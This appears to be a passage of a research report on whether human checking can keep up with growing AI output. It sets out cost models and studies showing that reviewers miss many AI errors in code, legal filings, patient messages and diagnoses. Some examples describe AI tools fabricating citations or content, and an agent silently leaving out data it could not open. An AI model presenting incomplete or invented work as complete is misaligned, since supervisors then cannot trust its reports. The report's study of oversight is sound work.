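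Developers can also use rubrics to train AI on hard-to-check work. They might pay lawyers to list what a good contract contains, then have a model grade thousands of the AI's drafts against the list. This can work without a cheap and reliable check for any single contract, as long as the grades are right often enough to improve the drafts on average. The trained AI's drafts will satisfy most of the list, so their remaining faults will tend to be ones the lawyers left out, which a supervising lawyer is also likely to miss.

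Sometimes a computer can score the work during training, but the supervisor can't score it once the model is in use. Suppose a bank trains a model to approve loans, using records of loans it made 15 years ago. The records show who repaid, so the training program can score every decision instantly. The manager who supervises the model has to wait years to learn whether today's borrowers will repay. Training in a simulator has the same problem. Engineers who put a leak in a simulated power plant know where it is, so they can score the model's answer, but the operators of a real plant don't know where a leak is.

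The last difficulty is volume, which can be a problem even when each piece of work is easy to check. If checking a reply to a customer takes two minutes, one person can check about 240 replies in an eight-hour day. A company whose AI system sends 50,000 replies a day would need more than 200 people to check them all.

### A model of two costs

Catalini and colleagues have the most ambitious model of where this leads. Every task in it has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. In the simple version, the cost to automate is

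c_A = i / K

where i ranks tasks from 0 (easiest to automate) to 1 (hardest), and K is the available computing power combined with recorded knowledge. As K grows, this cost falls for every task. The cost to verify is

c_H = w × t / S

where w is the wage, t is the feedback delay and S is the checker's experience. It is worth automating a task if c_A is below the wage, and worth checking the result if c_H is below a budget B, the most that anyone would pay for the check.

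Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wage is 100, experience is 10 and the budget is 50. A task with a delay of 0.5 costs 5 to check, which is within the budget. A task with a delay of 500 costs 5,000, so nobody checks it. The cut-off is a delay of 5, where checking costs the full budget of 50.

Hiring a more experienced expert may not help. If someone with twice the experience charges four times as much, the two checks cost 10 and 10,000 instead of 5 and 5,000. Catalini and colleagues call this a potential "verification cost disease".

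The two conditions sort all work into four regimes. The names are theirs, and the examples are rough guesses.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI can do it affordably** | Safe Industrial Zone (payroll) | Runaway Risk Zone (a merger memo) |
| **AI can't do it affordably** | Human Artisan Zone (tiling a wall) | Pure Tacit Zone (caring for someone with dementia) |

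The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. It can be misleading because it can be negative even when AI can do some tasks that nobody can afford to check. Suppose AI can affordably do 40 tasks out of 100, people can affordably check 60, and 25 are in both groups. The gap is −20 percentage points, but AI can do 15 tasks that people can't afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such tasks drive the risk.

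The two measures converge as computing gets cheaper. Once AI can do all 100 tasks, the gap is 40 points, and 40 tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone. This assumes that people can still check 60 of the tasks. Catalini and colleagues expect that number to fall because they think automation will remove the junior work through which people gain experience.

They also have a formula for the output that does harm because nobody checked it:

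X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

L is the amount of work that AI does, s is the share of it that people reliably check, and τ measures how well the AI's behaviour matches what people intended, from 0 to 1. With τ at 0.9, s at 0.7 and L at 100, the amount of harmful output, X, is 3. If the amount of work grows tenfold and the checked share falls to 0.4, X rises to 60, which is 20 times as much, even though the AI behaves as well as before. A firm may accept this if it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm.

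The weakest part of the model is its treatment of delay. Catalini and colleagues multiply the expert's wage by the delay because they count the whole period in which a mistake could go undiscovered and someone is responsible for it. A venture capitalist may spend only a few hours deciding to back a start-up but answer for the decision for years. That long responsibility is a real cost, but it has little to do with the expert's wage. If the invented wage is per hour, the forester's 40-year wait would bring the cost of checking one choice of tree to about 3.5 million, although a soil scientist might settle most of the question in a day.

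The formula also makes checks nearly free when mistakes come to light quickly. A badly translated safety warning could injure someone on the day it is printed, but a translator still needs an hour to read it beforehand. It would make more sense to add the two costs:

c = w × h + r × t

Here h is the number of hours the check takes, and r is the cost of each hour that a mistake might go undiscovered. An eight-hour review at a wage of 100 an hour costs 800 in labour however long the outcome takes to appear, and a longer delay adds only to the risk.

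The model also uses the same wage for the worker AI replaces and the expert who checks the AI. A general pay rise therefore pushes tasks towards the Runaway Risk Zone by making AI more attractive and checks more expensive. In practice, a law firm might replace a trainee with AI and have a partner check its work, and trainees' and partners' pay could change quite differently.

Nobody has calibrated the model to real occupations. Catalini and colleagues take the wage, the budget and the growth of computing power as given, and experience has no obvious unit. So the model can be used to see which way a change pushes a task, but not to estimate how much of today's work is already in the Runaway Risk Zone.

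### What happens when volume grows

Gan has a simpler equation for the checked share, the fraction of outputs that get a check before anyone uses them:

checked share = min{1, m + (1 − m)V / (κG)}

G is the number of outputs, m is the share that machines can check, V is the time people have for checking, and κ is the time each human check takes. If machines check 20% of outputs and people have time for half of the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the number of outputs doubles and nothing else changes, the checked share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. If machines can check everything, the checked share stays at 1 however many outputs there are.

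The problem is larger than the fall from 0.6 to 0.4 suggests. When output doubles from 100 to 200, the number of unchecked outputs triples from 40 to 120.

A firm can check more work by switching people from producing to reviewing, but only up to a limit. At the review times in GDPval, a firm whose professionals only reviewed could check about 3.7 times as much work as they used to produce.

Gan's equation treats every check as equally thorough, but people can cope with a heavier load by checking each item less carefully. Gan looked for signs of strain in the records of ICLR, a large machine learning conference that publishes all its reviews. The number of papers it reviewed rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026. The number of reviews more than kept pace, rising from 4,764 to 75,859, and each paper has received about four since 2021.

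The signs of strain are small. The average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, which is still longer than the 2019 average of 404. Reviewers' average confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a scale of 1 to 5, but nearly all of that drop came before ChatGPT existed. Gan doesn't claim that AI caused any of these changes.

ICLR also had an advantage that most organisations lack, because every extra paper comes with authors who know the field and could review other papers. From 2025, the conference required each paper to have an author who had signed up to review. A hospital that produces ten times as many AI-written reports doesn't get ten times as many doctors to check them.

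Gan also compared papers that rest on proofs with papers that rest on benchmark results, which someone could in principle check by rerunning the code. Reviews of the benchmark papers held up no better than reviews of the proof papers, although they should have if machines were doing some of the checking. The correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations fell from 0.55 to 0.38 for proof papers and from 0.56 to 0.37 for benchmark papers. (Recent papers have had less time to collect citations, so the comparison between the two groups is more informative than the fall.) Reviews of the benchmark papers likely did no better because ICLR doesn't rerun the code, and a mechanical check helps only if someone sets it up and uses it.

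Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives a reason to expect the human workload to keep growing with volume. In this model, human effort on a job is

H = (ν + v + c + d) × E

E is the number of decisions in the job, and ν is the share of them that are new to the AI, so a person has to specify what is wanted. The other three terms are the effort per decision spent checking the work, correcting it, and splitting it into pieces. In Liang's simulations, a much better AI agent cut human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36, but a job twice as long still took twice the effort. If the better agent led people to attempt ten times as much work, their total effort would more than quadruple.

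The simulations don't add much evidence, because the model assumes that every term is proportional to E. Liang acknowledges this, and also that the checking term could nearly vanish where machines can do the checks. The assumption also seems too strong for large batches of similar outputs. A random sample of 400 replies gives about as good an estimate of the error rate among a million replies as among 10,000, although it won't find the individual errors.

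People can check more reliable AI less often. Liang notes that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right. To keep the chance of no errors between checks above 80%, someone would have to check its work every 22 steps. If it got each step right 99.9% of the time, they could check every 223 steps. So if errors become ten times rarer, people can oversee about ten times as much work with the same number of checks, provided they notice the errors when they look.

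Errors may not be falling fast enough to offset growing use of AI. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate of leading models halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If the amount of work people use AI for more than doubles in that time, the total number of failures will rise.

### Why people hand work over without checking it

Some workers will skip a check that their employer would gladly pay for. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can either do a job personally or give it to AI, and who decides how hard to check what comes back. If the worker finds a mistake, the worker redoes the job. The chance that a delegated job turns out well is

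p = a + (1 − a) × f × h

where a is the AI's success rate, h is the worker's own success rate, and f is the share of the AI's mistakes that the worker catches.

In the main example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker but 26 to the employer, so the worker has less reason than the employer to care about mistakes.

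If a worker is too bad at spotting mistakes for checking to be worthwhile, the choice is between doing a job personally and delegating it unchecked. Suppose delegating lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, a loss the worker values at 1.4. The worker will then do the job personally if it takes effort worth 1.3, but delegate it if it takes effort worth 1.5. The worker won't delegate only half the jobs, because if delegating one job is worthwhile, delegating every job is. A small difference between two workers can therefore lead to completely different behaviour.

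A small improvement in the AI can have the same effect. If the job takes effort worth 1.25, the worker starts delegating once the AI's success rate passes about 66%. Jobs that used to succeed 75% of the time then succeed about 66% of the time.

A worker's results can get worse as the worker gets better at checking. Suppose the job takes effort worth 1.2. Once the worker can spot enough mistakes, it becomes worthwhile to delegate every job and check the results. At that point the worker catches only about a quarter of the AI's mistakes, and the success rate drops from 75% to about 71.5%. For the worker, the saved effort makes up for the extra failures, but the employer is worse off.

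The change from checked to unchecked delegation is less dramatic. As workers get worse at spotting mistakes, they put less effort into looking and eventually stop. A worker who is only just good enough for checking to be worthwhile might catch one mistake in 20. A slight loss of skill can therefore end the checks, but by then they were catching few mistakes. The switch from doing the work personally to delegating it with little or no checking is more worrying.

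Real behaviour is probably smoother than this. In another version of Huang and colleagues' model, delegation becomes steadily less attractive the more the worker delegates, so the worker delegates only some of the jobs. To show how the model can be fitted to real data, they use one doctor's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The doctor matched the experts completely on 17 X-rays when working alone and on 15 with help from AI, which cut the time spent by about a third. This fits the model's prediction, but a difference of two X-rays could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise only as an illustration.

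### Which work is most likely to escape supervision

Work is most at risk of going unsupervised if AI does it well enough for people to accept it, people already use AI for it, and checks are expensive or far too few. The evidence on the first two conditions is uneven.

The best data on what AI can do come from Mertens and colleagues. Across all 41 models, 60% of answers were good enough to use without edits, about 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better than an average worker's. The newest models in the study date from the third quarter of 2025, and the leading ones had success rates of about 70% on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Current models probably do much better, given how much GDPval scores rose over the following months. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, though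 they consider this the fast end of what is likely.

Massenkoff and McCrory calculate "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's work for which people already use Claude on the job. Fully automated tasks count in full, and tasks where Claude only assists count half. Computer programmers have the highest exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are at 67%. These figures cover only one company's AI, so they leave out a lot of AI use.

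Difficulty of checking may not be the main thing limiting the use of AI. Language models could speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematical jobs, but Claude covers just 33% of it, even though much of that work is unusually easy to check. Low use of AI in law or social work therefore doesn't show that people avoid it there because the work is hard to check, and use could rise quickly once other obstacles disappear.

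Lee and colleagues' data give an early view of what people are delegating to agents. Programmers again rank first, followed by software testers and management analysts. People are therefore building agents to write software, to check it, and to do a kind of consulting that is hard to check. The ranking is rough, because the people who publish such files on GitHub are mostly early adopters with technical skills, and because files are matched to tasks by how similar their text is. A file about analysing data might resemble a management analyst's task without any analyst ever using it.

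The table combines this evidence with the difficulty of checking. The last two columns are judgements.

| Work | AI's success rate in its field | Sign that people already use AI for it | Will it outgrow supervision? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll and data entry | 63.9% (office work) | 67% observed exposure for data entry keyers | Mostly not | Fairly high |
| Faults in code that tests don't cover | 55.6% (computing) | 75% observed exposure for programmers | Yes | High |
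| Replies to customers | 63.9% (office work) | Second-highest observed exposure | Yes for single replies, no for the overall error rate | Fairly high |
| Business analysis and advice | 55.6% (business and finance) | Management analysts third for agents | Yes | Moderate |
| Teaching and counselling | 61.0% and 61.5% | Little in these studies | Possibly | Low |
| Contracts and legal advice | 49.8% (law) | Little in these studies | Possibly, but later | Low |
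| Treatment decisions | 64.9% (doctors, nurses and similar) | No sign of Claude authorising drug refills | Not soon | Low |

Code is the clearest case of AI output outgrowing human checking, even though programming is the standard example of checkable work. Programmers already use AI for a larger share of their work than anyone else, and the volume of AI-written code is growing. A change can pass its tests and still have a security flaw, so somebody has to check every change for problems the tests don't cover. People don't have more time to do this just because AI writes code faster.

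Business analysis is a more uncertain case, but it could turn out to be worse. It has no equivalent of a software test, the results take years to appear, and managers often ask for analysis because they don't know the answer. AI's success rate in business and finance was the same as in computing. However, we lack good evidence that firms already act on this kind of AI output without reading it carefully. A consultant who uses AI for a first draft and then rewrites it is still supervising the work.

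Customer service is different because each reply is easy to judge. Companies won't read every reply, but they can estimate how often their AI is wrong from a random sample and from complaints.

The professions give less reason for confidence. In occupations that usually require at least a master's degree, Lee and colleagues find fewer matching agents than expected given the available tools, and the shortfall grows with pay. This could be because the work is hard to specify in advance, or because powerful professions can choose how fast to automate. If the second explanation is right, supervision in law and medicine depends on those professions remaining reluctant to automate, and their reluctance could weaken as AI improves and clients ask for lower fees. The success rate for law is also based on only 600 ratings.

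### Whether demand for checkers will close the gap

The shortage of checkers may partly correct itself. In Catalini and colleagues' model, cheap AI labour and skilled human judgement complement each other, so an hour of good judgement becomes more valuable as AI produces more. Firms should then pay more for it, and more people should train to provide it. Insurers and courts could also make firms willing to spend more on checks by making them pay for their AI's mistakes. The number of checks can grow quickly. At ICLR it grew 16-fold in seven years, although the conference relied on volunteers and a rule that made authors serve as reviewers.

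Gan found that employment has tended to grow faster in white-collar occupations that involve more evaluation, which is consistent with this. But the pattern goes back to 2012, and much of it may reflect rising demand for healthcare, education and management.

Gan also tested more directly whether AI is shifting work from producing to checking. If it were, execution-heavy occupations should have declined fastest in industries that adopted AI early. By one measure of adoption, they did between 2022 and 2025. But the estimate for 2016 to 2019 was about as large, though too uncertain to rule out chance, and the test found no effect over 2019 to 2025 as a whole. So there is little sign yet that AI is creating jobs for checkers, although that could change as firms use it for more tasks.

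Even if demand for checkers rises, it may not rise by enough. A firm has much less reason to hire them when its mistakes mostly hurt strangers than when it bears the losses itself. Experts also take years to train, and higher pay for them makes each check more expensive, so a firm could double its spending and get few extra checks.

If AI output grows tenfold and machines can't check a larger share of it than before, human checking capacity must also grow tenfold to keep the checked share the same. A profession growing 5% a year takes 47 years to expand that much. Hiring could cover much of the increase only if checks also became much quicker. If each check took a fifth of the time, twice as many checkers would be enough.

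## How well people catch errors in AI work

Adding more checkers will help only if they notice errors. Researchers measure this by giving people AI output with known errors and counting how many they miss. People often detect errors poorly, even in work that takes seconds to test.

### Programs that pass their tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to build six small functions each with an AI coding agent. The agent's first version was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it failed the supplied tests, and a comment explained why. In the last two it had a defect that the tests didn't cover. Participants had to pass the tests before handing over a function, but they knew the tests checked only basic functionality. They could also read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

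They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they noticed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although they probably spent some of the extra time on repairs. Their confidence ratings were almost no help in identifying misses. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the function met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

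In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the work beyond the compulsory tests, but in 23 cases the check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error by showing a balance above zero, while testing cancelled charges, which seems just as sensible, would not have revealed it.

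In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, in 30 of those they understood it, and in 26 they fixed it (the other two fixes came about in other ways). The main route therefore worked in

35/71 × 30/35 × 26/30 = 26/71

or 37% of cases. The first fraction is 49% and the other two are about 86% each, so most of the failures came before anyone had seen evidence of a fault. Skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six and seven people in those groups. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

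Programmers also struggle when they only have to judge one line of code at a time. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) had 86 programmers judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a program's result. Each programmer judged ten, half of them wrong, in 45 to 60 minutes. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, about what they would have scored by guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

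One faulty assertion was written for a program that looks for two numbers in a list that are close together. The assertion ignored pairs of equal numbers, which are as close as numbers can be. Comments explaining the assertions didn't help overall. People were less accurate with poor comments than with good ones, and more confident with poor comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99).

### Checks that people skip

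A fabricated legal citation is even easier to catch than a silent defect, and the check takes minutes. Yet in *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing every year even though courts have punished some of the people responsible. The count shows that many people skip this check, but it can't provide a detection rate because it leaves out everyone who looked up their citations and removed the false ones.

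A citation can be wrong even when the case is real. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described legal research tools that cite real cases for principles the cases don't support. A quick search of a legal database would confirm that these cases exist and falsely reassure the person checking.

Doctors who answer patients' messages have the medical record to check against. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe, and Medical Economics reports that all but one of the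 doctors sent at least one reply containing an error.

People can do much better when they know their job is to find errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which radiologists searched 200 reports for planted faults, such as left-right confusions, omissions and spelling mistakes. Senior radiologists caught 89% and the others 80%, and the fastest reader needed about 25 seconds a report. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, radiologists took 109 to 193 seconds a report. Spelling mistakes are easier to see than bad medical advice, so being told to look for errors probably explains only part of the gap between the radiologists and the primary care physicians.

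### Answers from the web

A user can check an AI agent's online research by repeating the search, but that takes much of the time the agent saved. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, on whether a record of the agent's steps would help people find errors.

One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. The most common problem, in six cases, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six users noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

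The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the questions also differed between the designs. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this reasoning, because it can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the page.

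The third study compared a new display that included the list with the old display. Half the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, and participants took just under four minutes per answer with either display. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose only because they rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

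### Diagnoses and data analyses

A reviewer often can't confirm a diagnosis on the spot, so they have to choose between the AI's judgement and their own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 65% of the time.

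Doctors trained in using AI also follow its bad advice. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered suggestions, and the rest could consult suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. The group with unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with altered suggestions scored 73.3%.

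Doctors who received only sound ChatGPT suggestions got the leading diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose suggestions were faulty in three of the six cases. Both groups had sound suggestions in the other three cases, so the difference on the faulty ones was probably about twice as large. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have without it.

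Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

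Some analyses contain no definite error for a reviewer to catch. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing personas studied the same four research questions and reached opposite conclusions. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics, who did not know that AI had produced the work, made 120 judgements of 40 of the analyses and judged those on both sides to be free of major methodological errors. They may well have been right, since statisticians can defend many different choices. But a manager who receives only one of the analyses could not tell from such a review whether its conclusion is true.

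### Why reviewers miss errors

Neat work used to be a rough sign of careful work, because someone who rushed a report usually left typos or tables that didn't add up. Language models produce tidy prose whether or not the content is right. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, compares AI to a very fast intern. The intern delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice, so a supervisor gets few clues about where to look for errors.

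Fluent text may make people more trusting, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly. In related evidence from Chanda and colleagues, doctors who had the right answer resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when they thought none of its cited sources supported it, but only 35% when they thought at least one did. These figures cover just 48 decisions. The doctors also rated the sources themselves, and those who already found the advice convincing may have read its sources generously, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference.

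Reviewers also relax when errors are rare. Feigh compares them to airport security staff, who are more likely to miss an unusual threat than a common one. Similarly, participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people had the second sequence, so this result is just suggestive.

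If rarity does matter this much, people catch a smaller share of errors in real work than many of the experiments suggest. In those experiments, between a fifth and a half of the items contain planted faults, and participants who meet several faults in an hour have good reason to stay alert. A clerk who reviews 200 replies a day, only one of which is wrong, has much less reason to do so.

People reviewing a draft also tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. The Pakistani trial is good evidence that the wrong suggestions themselves did damage, because participants were randomly assigned to receive them. Researchers use the term automation bias for accepting an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. This may be partly anchoring and partly a reasonable bet, since a doctor who has seen ten good suggestions in a row has some reason to trust the eleventh.

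Nothing tells a reviewer when to stop. The author of a letter knows it is finished when it covers everything the client asked about, but a reviewer who has found two mistakes can't tell whether there is a third. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when a perfectly sensible reviewer would stop. If a draft contains an error with probability q, and finding an error that is there takes κ minutes on average, the best checking time is

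V = κ ln(q/q*), where q* = κ/(c − R)

Here c is the number of minutes lost if an error gets through, and R is the number of minutes it takes to fix one during the review. With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, q* is about 0.85%, and a model with a lower error rate isn't worth checking. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if the model is wrong 10% of the time, and about 4 minutes if it is wrong 2% of the time.

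In both cases, about 0.85% of the finished work contains an error. A better model saves the reviewer time, but the error rate in the finished work doesn't fall until the model is good enough to leave unchecked. This result assumes that errors turn up at a steady rate during a search and that the reviewer knows q, which real reviewers usually don't. A reviewer who believes the model is ten times as reliable as it is can save about 12 minutes a draft but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. In Huang and colleagues' delegation model, too, people who are overly optimistic about the AI delegate too much work, which lowers quality.

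Omissions are common and leave no trace in the output. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 18% of 356 AI-drafted notes left something out and 11.5% contained something invented. Few of the omissions were serious. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one invention in 50 drafts. Five of six doctors deleted the invention, which described treatment nobody had given. When the doctors wrote notes by hand, they left out the same items as the AI 58% of the time. AI reviewers also struggle with omissions. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the seven that every system missed were all deletions.

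An omission matters more when it hides a failure. Suppose an agent can't open the sales figures for March and adds up the other 11 months. Unless the agent mentions this, the annual total looks complete, and a supervisor can't catch the mistake without asking which files the agent used. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant ranked the list of requirements first because, unlike the other two summaries, it showed what the agent had been unable to find.

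### What checking costs in working time

Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the figures against company filings, corrects two of them and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst spent less time on the brief, but someone else will have to deal with the two wrong figures.

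A firm can compare the time an AI tool saves with the extra errors it lets through by dividing one by the other. If the tool saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra errors in every 100 tasks, it saves 18/0.03, or 600, minutes for each extra error. The tool is worth using only if a typical error takes less than ten hours to put right. A wrong colour on a slide takes less than that, but a wrong figure in a loan application could take far longer.

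Trials that measure only total time can't show how much of it was spent checking. In a 2025 trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Lijo reanalysed the same 246 programming jobs and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the averaging method. The tools dated from early 2025, so the size of the slowdown probably no longer applies. The developers' mistaken belief is more relevant today because it suggests that people misjudge how long they spend supervising AI. GDPval is more useful for planning because it has separate timings for doing a task and judging an attempt.

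Checking can be tiring even when it's quick. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help with reading code increased developers' mental workload at every size of program and every level of experience. The paper's explanation is that developers still had to understand the code and now also had to compare the AI's account with their own. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed developers at two points in time, describes a move from writing code to supervising it. Supervising became a larger share of their work mainly because they wrote less code, and the survey found no increase in reviewing.

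A Dartmouth team studied 146,000 online conversations between patients and primary care doctors. AI drafts of the doctors' replies often missed the clinical context, and Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that these drafts could add editing work in some cases.

The extra work often falls on a colleague, a problem that *AI Debt* compares to one person running up a debt that someone else repays. The commercial website Founder Reports surveyed more than 2,000 American workers for *AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager's Workload*. In that survey, 57% of managers said they had fixed or redone work by colleagues who relied too heavily on AI, compared with 38% of staff who manage nobody. Another survey found that more than a third of employees rarely check AI output, as Allwork.Space reported in *One in Three Workers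 Skip Reviewing AI Output, Putting Accuracy at Risk* (2026).

There is less evidence for finance. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* cites a figure of perhaps 15 or more hours a week spent verifying information and correcting errors, but the figure comes from Sage, which sells accounting software. Surveys like these show that many workers feel burdened by checking, but they don't measure how long the checks take, and the companies behind them may benefit from an alarming number.

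The best-known trial with business professionals compared consultants with and without AI. Those with AI were 25% faster on tasks that suited the model. They were also faster on a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right. Lijo points out that the consultants may have trusted the model too much, or may have thought that work done for an experiment wasn't worth checking carefully.

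### When people with AI do better anyway

People who miss many of the AI's errors can still do better work with it than without it. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, the share of physicians' answers that were correct rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI. Of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, a net gain of 87.

The gains from AI assistance outnumber the losses by even more when the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings by pathologists. In 477 of them, the pathologist had been wrong without the AI and was right with it, while the AI was wrong in only 120. Even if the pathologists would have been right on their own in all 120 and had accepted the AI's error each time, the gains would have outnumbered the losses by about four to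 one.

In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the AI's responses. The cardiologists usually caught these fabrications, and their assessments had fewer errors overall with AI than without it. The true rate of fabrication may be higher, because the 6.5% includes only cases that someone noticed.

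These gains don't show that people are good at checking AI work. On 192 of Chanda and colleagues' questions, the published rates imply that the AI alone was right about seven times in eight, slightly better than the physicians' final score across all their questions. Copying the AI's good answers may therefore have helped the physicians more than their review improved the AI's answers. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, however, students with AI beat both unaided students and the AI alone, so they must have rejected or improved on some of its answers.

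In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced doctors improved with AI's help but specialists did not, and biased answers from the AI removed much of the improvement. So the doctors who gain most from AI may be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

### Whether easier checks catch more errors

The table lists the experiments roughly in order of how easily someone could check whether the work was correct. If checkability determined how many errors people catch, detection should fall steadily from programs to diagnoses. The second column is a judgement.

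| Work | Quickest good check | Share of items with faults | Errors caught or resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small programs | One well-chosen test, seconds | A third had silent defects | 39% |
| Assertions about code | One well-chosen input, seconds | Half | 49% |
| Replies to patients | A look at the record, minutes | 4 in 18 | About 25–35% |
| Answers from the web | A repeat of the search, minutes | Half | 54% |
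| Dermatology questions | A textbook or a specialist, minutes to days | About 1 in 8 | 65%, among doctors who were right at first |
| Mammograms | Further tests or follow-up, days to years | 12 in 40 | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |

Detection rates don't fall steadily as work gets harder to check. Small programs are the easiest item to check, yet they have one of the lower detection rates. This comparison is crude because the faults differ in subtlety and the reviewers in skill, and because a doctor resisting bad advice is doing a different task from a programmer finding a bug. But results also varied widely across Dissanayake and colleagues' six tasks, which all involved short Python functions. Participants fixed 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another. Knowing that a piece of work is a program is therefore little help in predicting whether a reviewer will find the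 fault.

Checkability probably still affects how much people defer to AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an automated answer the harder it is to corroborate. When work can be checked, an employer can also show people how their work turned out, which may help them catch more errors. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done after three tasks. In the next three, participants fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to run extra checks (about 91% did so in both rounds), but more of those checks tested the right thing. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks.

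A law firm could go further and require someone to open every case a brief cites. A similar rule would not have helped the statisticians, who examined the analyses as asked and still had no way to tell which conclusion was true.

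## What tests, proof checkers and AI reviewers can check

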